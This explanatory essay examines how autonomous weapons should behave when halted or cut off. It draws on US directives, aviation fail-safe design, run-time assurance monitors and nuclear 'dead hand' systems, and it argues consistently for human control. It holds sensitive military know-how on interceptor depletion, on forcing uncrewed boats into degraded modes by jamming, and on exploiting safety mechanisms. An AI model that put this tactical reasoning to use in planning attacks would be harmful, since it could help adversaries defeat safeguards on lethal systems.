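None of this determines what a weapon should do when somebody halts it. The closest default is that a weapon unable to finish within its commander's limits must break off or get further input from an operator. If its radio link is dead, it can't get that input and has to break off. The rule could also matter during a pause when the link works. If a loitering munition has permission to attack within a 40-minute window and is paused for an hour, the permission expires before the pause ends.

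The Department of Defense's 2012 rule for lost communications was nearly the reverse of a defense-preserving default, because it limited a cut-off weapon to targets an operator had already chosen. Suppose a semi-autonomous missile boat had orders to strike a ship and lost its link while a missile was heading toward the boat. Under the rule, it could still attack the ship but could not shoot down the missile, because nobody had selected the missile as a target.

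The rule was presumably meant to stop a drone from becoming a fully autonomous weapon whenever its radio failed, which is a reasonable aim. The 2023 version dropped the rule and did not replace it with another lost-link rule.

The glossary of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive also counts against a full halt as a general safety measure. Under its definition, minimizing failures means making unintended engagements acceptably rare while the weapon still does its job, not reaching "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." A full halt that left a destroyer unable to shoot down missiles would not meet that goal.

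### The revision that is due

The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended on September 3. The revision is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal. On September 23, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the senior review as a current requirement. No revised directive appears to have been public by early December, although the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

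Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried about what a hurried revision might leave out, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a June 12 letter how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an accident, so that the host country would restrict American use of its bases. That danger applies to a partial halt too, because an enemy could provoke the defenses that stay on during the pause.

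NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defense official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But for an exempt defensive system, the directive requires only an operator who is able to stop it, and with two seconds left before impact, the operator would probably not have time to do so.

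The Senate's draft of this year's defense authorization bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, as NOTUS reported in June. Those incident reports could provide the first decent estimates of *q*, the chance that automatic defenses fire by mistake.

The Pentagon is moving toward faster defense against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in a memo of November 5, 2026, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction." He added that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions." The memo responds largely to unauthorized drones over American bases and does not address pausing a war. Still, officials who must record such delays and denials as risks are unlikely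 to choose a default that switches defenses off.

Wood and Hamilton describe a problem that could undermine any default, whatever the new directive contains. Militaries have good reason to retrain their models on fresh battlefield data, but testing a new version can take longer than building the next one. Small changes in the training data can also alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace. After retraining, a boat that had correctly ignored reconnaissance drones might fire on them. This is a reason to put the rules for a halt in a separate component that rarely changes and can physically lock the strike launchers, regardless of the target-recognition model's output.

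### A mode table for the two naval groups

The sea is a favorable place to try a partial halt, because a missile skimming the waves at 300 meters per second is hard to mistake for a civilian. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter, but not in close ground combat. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. He authorized his men to fire, but the location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. A halted ground robot that could still defend itself would have to determine whether a person running toward it was attacking or fleeing. Ramos may be too optimistic about airspace, given the Patriot accidents.

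The table shows one possible partial halt for the destroyers, missile boats and loitering munitions in the earlier example. The entries are illustrative and do not come from any navy's rules. They follow two principles: a machine may shoot on its own only when a crew is in danger and there are seconds left, and a person decides whenever there is time.

| Component | Permitted automatically | Inhibited | Left to a human |
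|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer's point defense | Fire at missiles and drones about to hit the destroyer | Fire at objects that are leaving or passing by | Fire at an aircraft or boat that may have people aboard |
| Destroyer's longer-range interceptors | Track incoming objects and prepare a shot | Fire at ships or at targets on land | Launch at a missile that is still minutes away |
| Missile boats' defenses | Jam or dodge any incoming missile; shoot down one about to hit the destroyer | Fire at other vessels | Shoot down a missile aimed at an uncrewed boat |
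| Strike missiles not yet launched | Nothing | Launch | Counter-fire at a launcher, on the captain's order |
| Strike missiles in flight | Break off or self-destruct on receiving the halt order | Switch to a new target | Nothing |
| Loitering munitions | Circle on their own side, then fly home or ditch when fuel runs low | Dive on a target or approach the other group | Move to a new holding area |
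| Radars | Search, track and guide interceptors | Lock onto the other group's ships to aim weapons | Shut down as a signal of restraint |
| Jammers | Jam the homing radar of an incoming missile | Jam the other group's command radios | Nothing |
| Radios | Receive orders and report position and weapon status | Send target data to strike weapons | Contact the other group |

Jamming the other group's command radios is blocked because it could keep that group's boats from receiving the pause order, and they would then attack the side doing the jamming. The block on longer-range interceptors has to depend on the target as well as the launcher, because some interceptors can also hit ships.

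Counter-fire at a launcher is the hardest entry to justify. Shooting down the two missiles a boat has fired does nothing about those it still has aboard. Interceptors also run out. A group that has 40 interceptors and fires two at each incoming missile can engage only 20 missiles. If the other group has 32, the last 12 face only guns and jammers. A group ordered to intercept but never hit back may therefore lose slowly, and its opponent can calculate this too.

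Even so, a machine should probably not make this decision. A single missile launched after the pause order may come from a boat that never received the order or failed to obey it, and nobody aboard the target can tell at first. Sinking the boat may kill people, and it gives the other group's software a real attack to respond to, which is how the feedback loop in a flash war begins. Waiting is also less risky here than it is for interception, because the captain has seconds to stop the missile but usually minutes to decide whether to fire on the boat. That is long enough to ask fleet command whether the other side has admitted a fault. Under the US standing rules, the captain could still fire without waiting for an answer.

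Under the 2005 US rules, unit self-defense includes defending other US forces nearby. Defending an ally's warship or a passing tanker requires separate authorization, so a boat's software would need to know whose ships it is guarding. The larger difficulty is the area the boat has to cover. A boat that protects only itself might treat objects within 2 kilometers as possible threats. If it also has to protect a destroyer 10 kilometers away, with the same margin around it, it needs to cover a radius of 12 kilometers. That is 36 times the area, with many more chances to mistake a stray drone or a helicopter for an attack.

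The table allows that risk for the destroyer, which has people aboard, but not for the uncrewed boats. The boats may jam or dodge, but they need a person's permission to shoot in their own defense. This rule is stricter than US policy and is the table's most debatable entry. An opponent could destroy the boats one at a time while their operators hesitated, and each loss would leave the destroyer with less protection. A navy that expected this might let the boats shoot back once it had confirmed a first attack.

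If a boat loses its radio link, everything in the last column must be inhibited, because nobody can give the order. The case for inhibiting automatic interception is less clear-cut. The US exemption assumes an operator who can stop an engagement, so a boat that keeps its guns active while out of contact arguably falls outside the policy. A cautious designer would let the boat keep jamming and dodging but leave the shooting to the destroyer, whose crew can switch a gun off by hand.

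## The case for continuing with reduced functions

A missile boat is running with reduced functions if it has lost its radio link and locked its guns but still steers, jams and dodges. Engineers design machines to work this way when stopping is dangerous. Vyas and Xu (2024), in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a fail-safe stop is not enough for highly automated cars, partly because the driver may not be ready to take over. Aviation faced the same problem earlier because an aircraft can't safely stop in flight.

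### Landing in fog

If an airliner's autopilot fails 50 feet above a runway in thick fog and switches off, the pilots have a few seconds to take over and land on a runway they can't see. Regulators distinguish two kinds of automatic landing system by what happens after such a failure.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* defines a fail-passive system as one that causes no significant change in the aircraft's path or attitude when it fails. The pilots then take over. In Europe, EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) allows this to happen at most once in 1,000 approaches below the decision height, where pilots must give up the approach if they can't see the runway. The manufacturer also has to show that pilots can climb away safely from any point down to touchdown, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

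A fail-operational automatic landing system can finish the landing after one of its components fails. This matters most in Category III operations, where the decision height may be below 100 feet or there may be none. EASA requires the chance of losing the whole system close to the ground to be "extremely remote." The FAA defines that term as between one in a billion and one in ten million per landing.

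The correct response to a fault also depends on the aircraft's height. Above a preset "alert height," the pilots abandon the approach if one redundant part fails. Below it, the aircraft continues, because landing with one broken part is then safer than the alternatives. The remaining system is fail-passive, so a second failure would still leave the pilots in control of a stable aircraft.

### How far redundancy goes

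Fail-operational systems depend on spare channels, which are separate sets of sensors and computers doing the same job. A computer comparing two channels can detect that they disagree but may not be able to identify which is wrong. A third channel lets it use the result that two of them agree on. The Airbus A330's flight computers normally use the middle of three airspeed readings. If one reading differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both.

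Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that two channels fail in the same hour is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. A third channel would bring the chance of losing all three down to one in a trillion. (A system that needs a majority does worse, since it loses its vote when any two of the three fail, which happens about three times in 100 million hours.)

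These figures collapse if some failures hit every channel at once. Let *p* be the chance that a channel fails in a given hour, *c* the share of failures that are common to all channels, and *n* the number of channels. The chance of losing all of them is then roughly

*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)ⁿ.

More channels shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The table uses *p* = 0.0001 and, purely for illustration, *c* = 1%.

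| Channels | All fail in one hour, no shared failures | All fail in one hour, 1% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 990,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |

Adding channels can't bring the rate below one in a million, so designers would do better to reduce *c*, usually by building the channels differently from one another. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, says that the main common-cause worry in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that design diversity is the established defense. EASA likewise requires special precautions to keep redundant parts of a landing system from disconnecting together.

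The risk of failure also depends on the length of exposure. An airliner spends about 20 seconds below an alert height of 200 feet, so a failure rate of one in a million per hour comes to about six in a billion per landing. A pause at sea could last for days. At the same hourly rate, the chance that at least one of six boats fails completely in one day is about one in 7,000.

### The Airbus control laws

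Airliners also show how a machine can lose functions in a planned order. On modern Airbus aircraft, computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. In the baseline mode, which Airbus (2023) calls "normal law," the computers keep the aircraft within set limits. On the A330, for example, they keep the nose from pitching more than 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*. They also prevent a stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

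Certain faults put the aircraft into alternate law, which still limits the forces on the airframe but drops other protections, including the automatic limit on pitch. Further faults lead to direct law, which removes all the protections and the autopilot and lets the stick move the control surfaces directly. Any one of the A330's five flight control computers can fly the aircraft this way. If all five temporarily lose power, the pilots can hold level flight with mechanical controls while they restart the computers. Boeing's 777 has a similar sequence, but even in its normal mode the controls only resist dangerous commands, and the pilot can override them.

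As faults accumulate, an Airbus airliner drops its automatic limits first and keeps the pilot's direct control longest, because the pilot can supply the missing judgment. An uncrewed missile boat has no pilot aboard, so its designers should reverse the order. Early in a failure, the boat should lose its ability to fire, and it should keep its limits on where it can go and what it can do for as long as possible.

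Relying on people can fail even when they are on board. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The probes were meant to back each other up, but they were all exposed to the same ice. When their readings diverged, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to alternate law, a flight-control mode with fewer protections. The aircraft could still fly, but the copilots stalled it, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that investigators mainly blamed pilot errors, including a failure to recognize the stall, and a lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

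The crew had one aircraft to manage. If jamming or bad software pushed six missile boats into a reduced mode, their operators would face six such handovers at once, probably in the middle of an attack.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The Airbus sequence responds to broken parts, so it would not catch a learned controller that is running normally but selects a dangerous action. Engineers handle that case with run-time assurance, in which a simple program monitors a complex one and takes over before the complex one causes harm.

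The original version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, too complex to verify, normally runs the system. A simple controller that engineers can verify stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system nears the edge of its safe region. The monitor has to switch early enough for the simple controller to prevent a crash.

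Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a fielded system that works this way. It compares a fighter's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It performs only this simple maneuver, then returns control to the pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths. The US Air Force began installing the system on F-16s in 2014, and in 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had blacked out in a hard turn.

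Singletary and colleagues tested a less abrupt version, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16 known as the X-62A VISTA. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, right now. The current state counts as safe if the turn would keep the aircraft within every limit and leave it in a condition it can hold indefinitely. From this prediction the software computes a safety margin *h*, which is zero at the edge of the safe region. It then blends the two sets of commands:

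command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = *e*^(−β*h*) and β is a positive constant.

λ is close to zero when the aircraft is far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. Over five flights in September 2024, the system completed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break through an altitude limit or a virtual fence. The g-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a g because the software used a simplified model of the aircraft. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

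A human flew all 14 tests. The VISTA can also fly under AI control, and the method would probably work then too, because it does not depend on who or what issues the commands. But a learned controller could push against the limits in ways no test pilot would think to try. *GURU* extends the same pattern to whole teams of learned agents, placing a rules engine between the agents and validated algorithms, such as one for avoiding other aircraft.

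A backup that can only stop the vehicle will sometimes stop it needlessly. Bansal and colleagues address this in self-driving cars with a checker that, when it rejects a plan, sends the violated limit back to the learned planner and requests another plan. The backup takes over only if the second plan also fails the check. They prove that the final action is always safe if the checker never approves an unsafe action, a safe fallback always exists, and the software is operating in the conditions its designers specified. A missile boat could use this method for navigation. If its planner proposed a route across an agreed line, the checker would send that limit back and request a new route.

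The method is much less useful for deciding what to shoot. An earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on guarantees that a car's laser sensor will detect any obstacle whose height *y* at distance *x* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and its software. The guarantee does not cover what kind of object the obstacle is. A verified checker on a missile boat could similarly enforce a boundary or time limit, or keep the launcher locked, but it could not prove that a radar contact is a warship rather than a ferry.

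*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most of this research protects the vehicle but not its mission. The paper's method also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Continuing with reduced functions becomes controversial for a weapon because protecting its mission could mean protecting its ability to attack.

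### Why armies want weapons that carry on

A weapon that aborts its attack whenever its link drops is much less useful against an enemy with jammers. Defenders tend to put jammers near what they want to protect, so an attacking drone often loses contact as it gets close. Suppose 80 of every 100 loitering munitions lose their link in the last kilometer. If those 80 break off, only 20 reach their targets, and an army would have to launch 500 to get 100 through.

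Militaries want software that can finish an attack on a target a person has already chosen, even if the weapon loses its link to the operator. The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost links allowed this. It is the most defensible form of continued attack, because a person has approved the target and the machine only has to reach it. Some drones in Ukraine avoid jamming by trailing a fiber-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control but limits how far the drone can go.

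The case for continuing is considerably weaker during a pause. A munition that has lost its link can't receive the order to stop, so it may sink a ship ten minutes after both governments agreed to hold fire. The chance that a pause begins during any particular 20-minute flight is tiny in the middle of a long war, but it could be substantial in the first hours of a crisis, when both sides may also be jamming heavily. Before launch, commanders could choose whether a munition that loses its link may finish its task or must break off, which is the safer setting in a crisis. They could also give any permission to finish a short expiry time.

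### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Aircraft faults are mostly accidental, and redundancy calculations rely on that. A jammer, however, can block every radio on the same band, which pushes *c*, the share of failures common to all channels, close to 100%, so a second radio on that band adds almost nothing. A satellite or laser link would help more, but an enemy can look for ways to attack those too, and can attack all the links at once when they are needed most.

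An enemy can also exploit the safety mechanisms. False satellite-navigation signals might cause a boat's monitor to detect a boundary crossing that never happened, so that the backup controller takes over a boat that was working properly. Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, show that adding a safety mechanism to a car can create new targets for intruders. Security measures can also undermine safety, for example when a firewall blocks a message that the safety system needs. Requiring strong proof of identity for every order makes it hard to trick a boat into attacking, but the same check might reject a genuine order to halt. A navy could require less proof for a halt than for permission to resume, but this would make false halts easier.

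Copies of one AI model also share their mistakes. If six boats run the same recognition software and all identify a ferry as a warship, their agreement is little more evidence than a single identification. Using different models may help less than expected. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, although some of the models may have seen some of the answers during training.

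These numbers should not be applied directly to missile boats, because they come from language models answering questions, not from software classifying ships, and the 60% figure covers only cases where both models failed. Jo (2026) also warns in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on how the researcher assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions are chosen. Still, navies have few recordings of real attacks to train on, so models from different suppliers may well learn from much of the same data. Designers should therefore assume that the models share errors until tests show otherwise.

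The most important difference between an airliner and an attack weapon is who benefits when the machine continues. An airliner landing automatically continues below its alert height because that is safest for the people on board and usually for people on the ground. Attack weapons seldom reach an equivalent point. A munition can usually turn toward open water until the last second or two of its dive, and an unlaunched missile can stay in its tube. Continuing may help win the battle, but that is a military reason rather than a safety one. Point defense on a crewed ship is comparable to automatic landing because people die within seconds if it stops at the wrong moment.

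### Keeping the halt working while the weapons lock

"Continuing with reduced functions" therefore covers two proposals that a navy should judge separately. Keeping the boat afloat, under control and able to receive orders has few opponents and makes a pause safer. Keeping its weapons able to fire needs a separate justification for each weapon.

The circuit that receives and carries out a halt order should be fail-operational, because if it breaks, nobody can stop the live weapon. Suppose a loitering munition has two halt receivers, and each fails to respond to one order in 1,000. If either receiver can halt the munition alone, and 1% of failures affect both, about one order in 90,000 fails. For a swarm of 100, the chance that at least one munition stays live after a halt order drops from nearly 10% with one receiver each to about 0.1% with two. But false halts become roughly twice as common,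 because a fault in either receiver can cause one.

Launching a strike missile should require permission from two separate channels, so that the launcher stays locked if either one fails or loses power. The same requirement would be dangerous for a destroyer's point-defense gun, because it roughly doubles the chance that the gun fails to fire at an incoming missile. A navy might reasonably let one working channel fire that gun, provided the crew can switch it off by hand.

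### A ladder of reduced modes for the two naval groups

The table illustrates a possible sequence for the six uncrewed missile boats in each group and does not describe any navy's practice. In every mode, the halt receivers run on their own battery.

| Mode | What puts a boat there | What keeps working | What stops | Who may move it back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full operation | Normal orders | Everything | Nothing | Does not apply |
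| 2. Attack suspended | A pause order or automatic trigger | Radar, radio, jamming, dodging, interception for the destroyer | Strike missiles | The commander who ordered the pause, or a superior |
| 3. Out of contact | No valid signal for two minutes | Steering, radar, jamming, dodging | All fire | An operator, once the link returns, and only to mode 2 |
| 4. Sensors in doubt | Sensors disagree, or tests find false tracks | A simple autopilot, collision avoidance, position reports | All fire and jamming | An engineer who has found the fault, with the operator's agreement |
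| 5. Adrift | The simple autopilot or steering fails | Lights and a position beacon | Engine, radar and launchers | A crew that boards and inspects the boat |

The strike launchers should lock as soon as the link drops, without waiting two minutes, because missing a chance to attack during a brief interruption does little harm.

A boat can move down the ladder automatically but needs a person to move it back up. Stolte and colleagues found that some engineers include a similar rule in their definition of fail-safe: a system must stay in its safe state until someone takes a further step, such as resetting it from outside. The Air France accident shows one reason for this. The cockpit's steering cues disappeared and reappeared automatically several times as the airspeed readings failed and recovered. The autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot switched it back on. A boat whose weapons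 switched on and off with the quality of its radio signal would be just as confusing, and the other side might take each change for preparation to attack.

Whoever restores a boat's functions should have authority over whatever reduced them. An operator can confirm that a link is working again but should not end a pause that a government ordered. A boat that loses contact while in full operation therefore returns only to mode 2 when contact resumes, because a pause may have begun in the meantime. The operator has to check with the commander before releasing its strike missiles.

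The other machines need fewer fallback modes. The destroyer has a crew, so losing the link to fleet command should not disable its point defense. The loitering munitions have to fly home or ditch if they lose contact or their sensors become unreliable.

The ladder's main weakness is that an enemy can force boats down it by jamming them. Suppose the group fires its interceptors in pairs, and the boats carry 16 of the 40 in the earlier example. Two minutes of jamming would put all six boats into mode 3 and cut the number of missiles the group can engage from 20 to 12. Letting the boats fire without supervision would restore those interceptors, but it would also leave six armed boats unsupervised during a crisis. It would be better to carry most of the interceptors on the destroyer, where a crew can supervise them, and to equip the boats mainly with jammers and decoys.

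The boats still depend on someone being alive and in contact to release them. An enemy that kills the commanders and cuts the communication links could keep every strike missile on the boats locked for the rest of the war.

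## The case for automatic retaliation

A fail-deadly default removes the reward for killing an enemy's commanders. Its defenders intend it to prevent attacks, so they consider it successful if it never fires.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out much of the reasoning for automatic retaliation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Retaliating after a devastating attack saves nobody, so an attacker may hope that the survivors will see no point in it. A government can make its threat more believable by giving up its freedom to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it, and an automatic response gives up nearly all of that freedom.

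Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. A government may be unwilling to start a nuclear war on purpose over a blockade, yet it can take steps that make one more likely to start anyway, and its opponent has to take that risk seriously. A threat can therefore work without being certain. Suppose an attacker gains *G* if nobody responds and loses *L* if somebody does, and let *r* be the chance of a response. Attacking is a bad bet when

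*rL* > (1 − *r*)*G*, or equivalently *r* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If an attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from success, any chance of retaliation above 1% is enough to deter it. This weakens the case for full automation, since officers who might well refuse to launch can still deter an attack. But the 1% threshold applies only if the attacker can expect peace by holding back. A government that expects its enemy to strike within the hour may attack despite a much higher chance of retaliation.

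### Where people remain in the nuclear systems

The Soviet Union probably came closest to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, went into service in 1985. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, describes how it worked, drawing largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it:

1. A high official had to switch the system on during a crisis.
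2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they found one, the system checked its links to the General Staff's war room. If a link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down.
4. If the links were dead, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

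If that person chose to launch, special command missiles would take off first and radio launch orders to the weapons that had survived.

Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch, and he said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human. When asked, he could not say what he would do in the bunker himself.

Other insiders disagree about how automatic Perimeter became. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published and summarized a 1995 study for which a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officials. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored a trigger driven directly by sensors but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the military did deploy an automatic trigger, for use only in crises.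 Given this disagreement, Perimeter is poor evidence that the Soviet government trusted a machine to order retaliation, though it is good evidence that the government wanted retaliation to be assured.

Britain gets a similar result with handwritten letters. Each prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are destroyed unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Because their existence is public but their contents are secret, a prime minister can privately decide against retaliation without losing much of the deterrent effect. A commander still has to conclude that the government is gone, open the letter and act on it.

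The United States focused on making sure a human's order would reach its forces. From the 1960s until the early 1990s, its Emergency Rocket Communications System used rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack destroyed the normal links, crews could launch a rocket to broadcast the order to surviving forces. The hardware resembled Perimeter's command missiles, but people had to issue the order and launch the rocket. According to Thompson, the Americans also had the necessary sensors but never connected them to the rockets to make the system automatic, because they feared accidents. Instead, they kept an airborne command post flying around the clock from 1961 to 1990, with a crew able to give the launch order.

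Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, used nearly the opposite default for its aircraft. On a warning, bombers could take off and fly toward the Soviet Union, but they turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. This let commanders get the bombers off their vulnerable airfields without committing them to an attack. An enemy could exploit this default by destroying the transmitters, which is one reason the airborne command post and the rockets mattered.

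Yet Strategic Air Command also developed a fail-deadly device for individual bombers. Once armed, it would detonate the nuclear weapons on board if the aircraft fell below a preset altitude, most likely because the enemy had shot it down. The command could accept different defaults for starting an attack and for a crew already ordered to carry one out.

### The debate over an American "dead hand"

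Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) that faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. An attacker could also use hard-to-detect cruise missiles to disable parts of the command network before the main strike.

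They suggested that the president could choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledged that this would go well beyond a dead man's switch, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Perimeter's sensors, by contrast, were designed to detect explosions that had already happened, which are much easier to confirm than distant launches.

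Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They weighed three other responses: forces that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on strong intelligence, and putting American weapons close enough to adversaries to push them into arms control. They conceded that AI fails often and cannot train on repeated nuclear wars as a Go program trains on repeated games. They also wrote that their primary concern was not which option the United States chose.

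Their own first alternative, ensuring that enough weapons survive an attack, is the best argument against automation. Nobody would then have to decide within six minutes, and a successor could order retaliation hours later. American missile submarines already give the president much of this security. Somebody with authority must still survive and be able to reach the submarines, which calls for better communications and a clear line of succession.

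The proposal found few allies. Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted its similarities to the Soviet system, and O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019) argued that the idea should stay dead. Another reply in War on the Rocks said the public debate consisted largely of film jokes and angry tweets. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, said nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause" about adopting AI (Breaking Defense, *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, 2019). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that when specialists debated AI in nuclear command again in January 2025, neither side wanted a computer to decide on a launch.

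Shanahan, now retired, has since argued in a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, that the most consequential risk may instead come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. That risk also applies to the officer in Perimeter's bunker. A person who sees only what the machine displays can refuse to launch, but has little basis for judging whether the attack is real.

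### What governments have promised

All five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes have endorsed human control over nuclear use in some form. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements as of July 2026, and the wording differs in ways that matter for a dead hand.

- **United States:** In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.
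- **China:** Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 said that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must stay under human control.
- **Russia:** Its 2026 report to the treaty's review conference said that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role," with strict oversight by the top political and military leadership.

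The American wording would rule out Lowther and McGiffin's system, in which the president decides beforehand and a machine carries out the decision. Russia's wording is looser, and a government could argue that Perimeter complies because a leader switches it on and an officer makes the final choice. The governments have not agreed on definitions, so nobody can settle that argument by citing a text.

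The latest statement also covers conventional weapons. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how this will work.

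These are policy statements that a later leader could drop. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments readily disavow letting AI make launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls for a formal commitment and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps toward nuclear escalation.

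The United States, at least, shows little sign of rushing to automate. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, at the Pentagon, AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

### How rare false triggers must be

Even a government free of any promise should automate retaliation only if the attacks it deters outweigh the wars it starts by accident. Let Δ*p* be the fall in the yearly chance of an attack, *A* the cost of an attack, *f* the yearly chance of a false trigger and *W* the cost of the war that follows. Automation pays only if

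Δ*p* × *A* > *f* × *W*.

Suppose automation cuts the yearly chance of an attack by 0.5 percentage points, and an accidental war does ten times as much harm as an attack. For automation to reduce expected harm, *f*, the yearly chance of a false trigger, must stay below 0.005 ÷ 10, which is 0.05%, or one false trigger in 2,000 years.

Nobody could demonstrate such a rate from experience. If false triggers occur at random, a government would need about 6,000 years of operation without a false trigger to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05% per year. Simulations can add test hours, but they cover only the failures that testers think to simulate.

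The assumed benefit is also generous. Automation can't cut the chance of an attack by 0.5 percentage points unless that chance was already at least 0.5%. If submarines have already reduced it to 0.1%, even perfect deterrence would justify a false-trigger rate of at most 0.01%. The formula also leaves out the people who die when retaliation works as intended.

A false alarm in January 1995 shows why the time limit matters. Russian officers saw a rocket on their warning screens and alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who followed its path on the terminal in his command briefcase. It was a scientific rocket launched from Norway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the Russians recognized the mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for deciding on a response. Russian officials later said that the West had exaggerated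 the incident. But a machine with six minutes to respond, the time that worried Lowther and McGiffin, would have had to do so before the mistake was discovered.

If an officer in the system refuses nine out of ten false triggers, the machine's error rate can be ten times higher, or 0.5% a year in the first example, without raising the risk of mistaken retaliation. The officer might also refuse after a real attack, but nuclear deterrence can usually still work because even a small chance of retaliation is very frightening. Removing the officer would therefore make mistaken retaliation much more likely and strengthen deterrence only slightly.

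Perimeter's builders argued more convincingly that it made Soviet leaders less likely to fire by mistake. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and impact. Leaders could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation for a real attack was certain. If the radar had only detected a flock of geese, no missiles would be launched.

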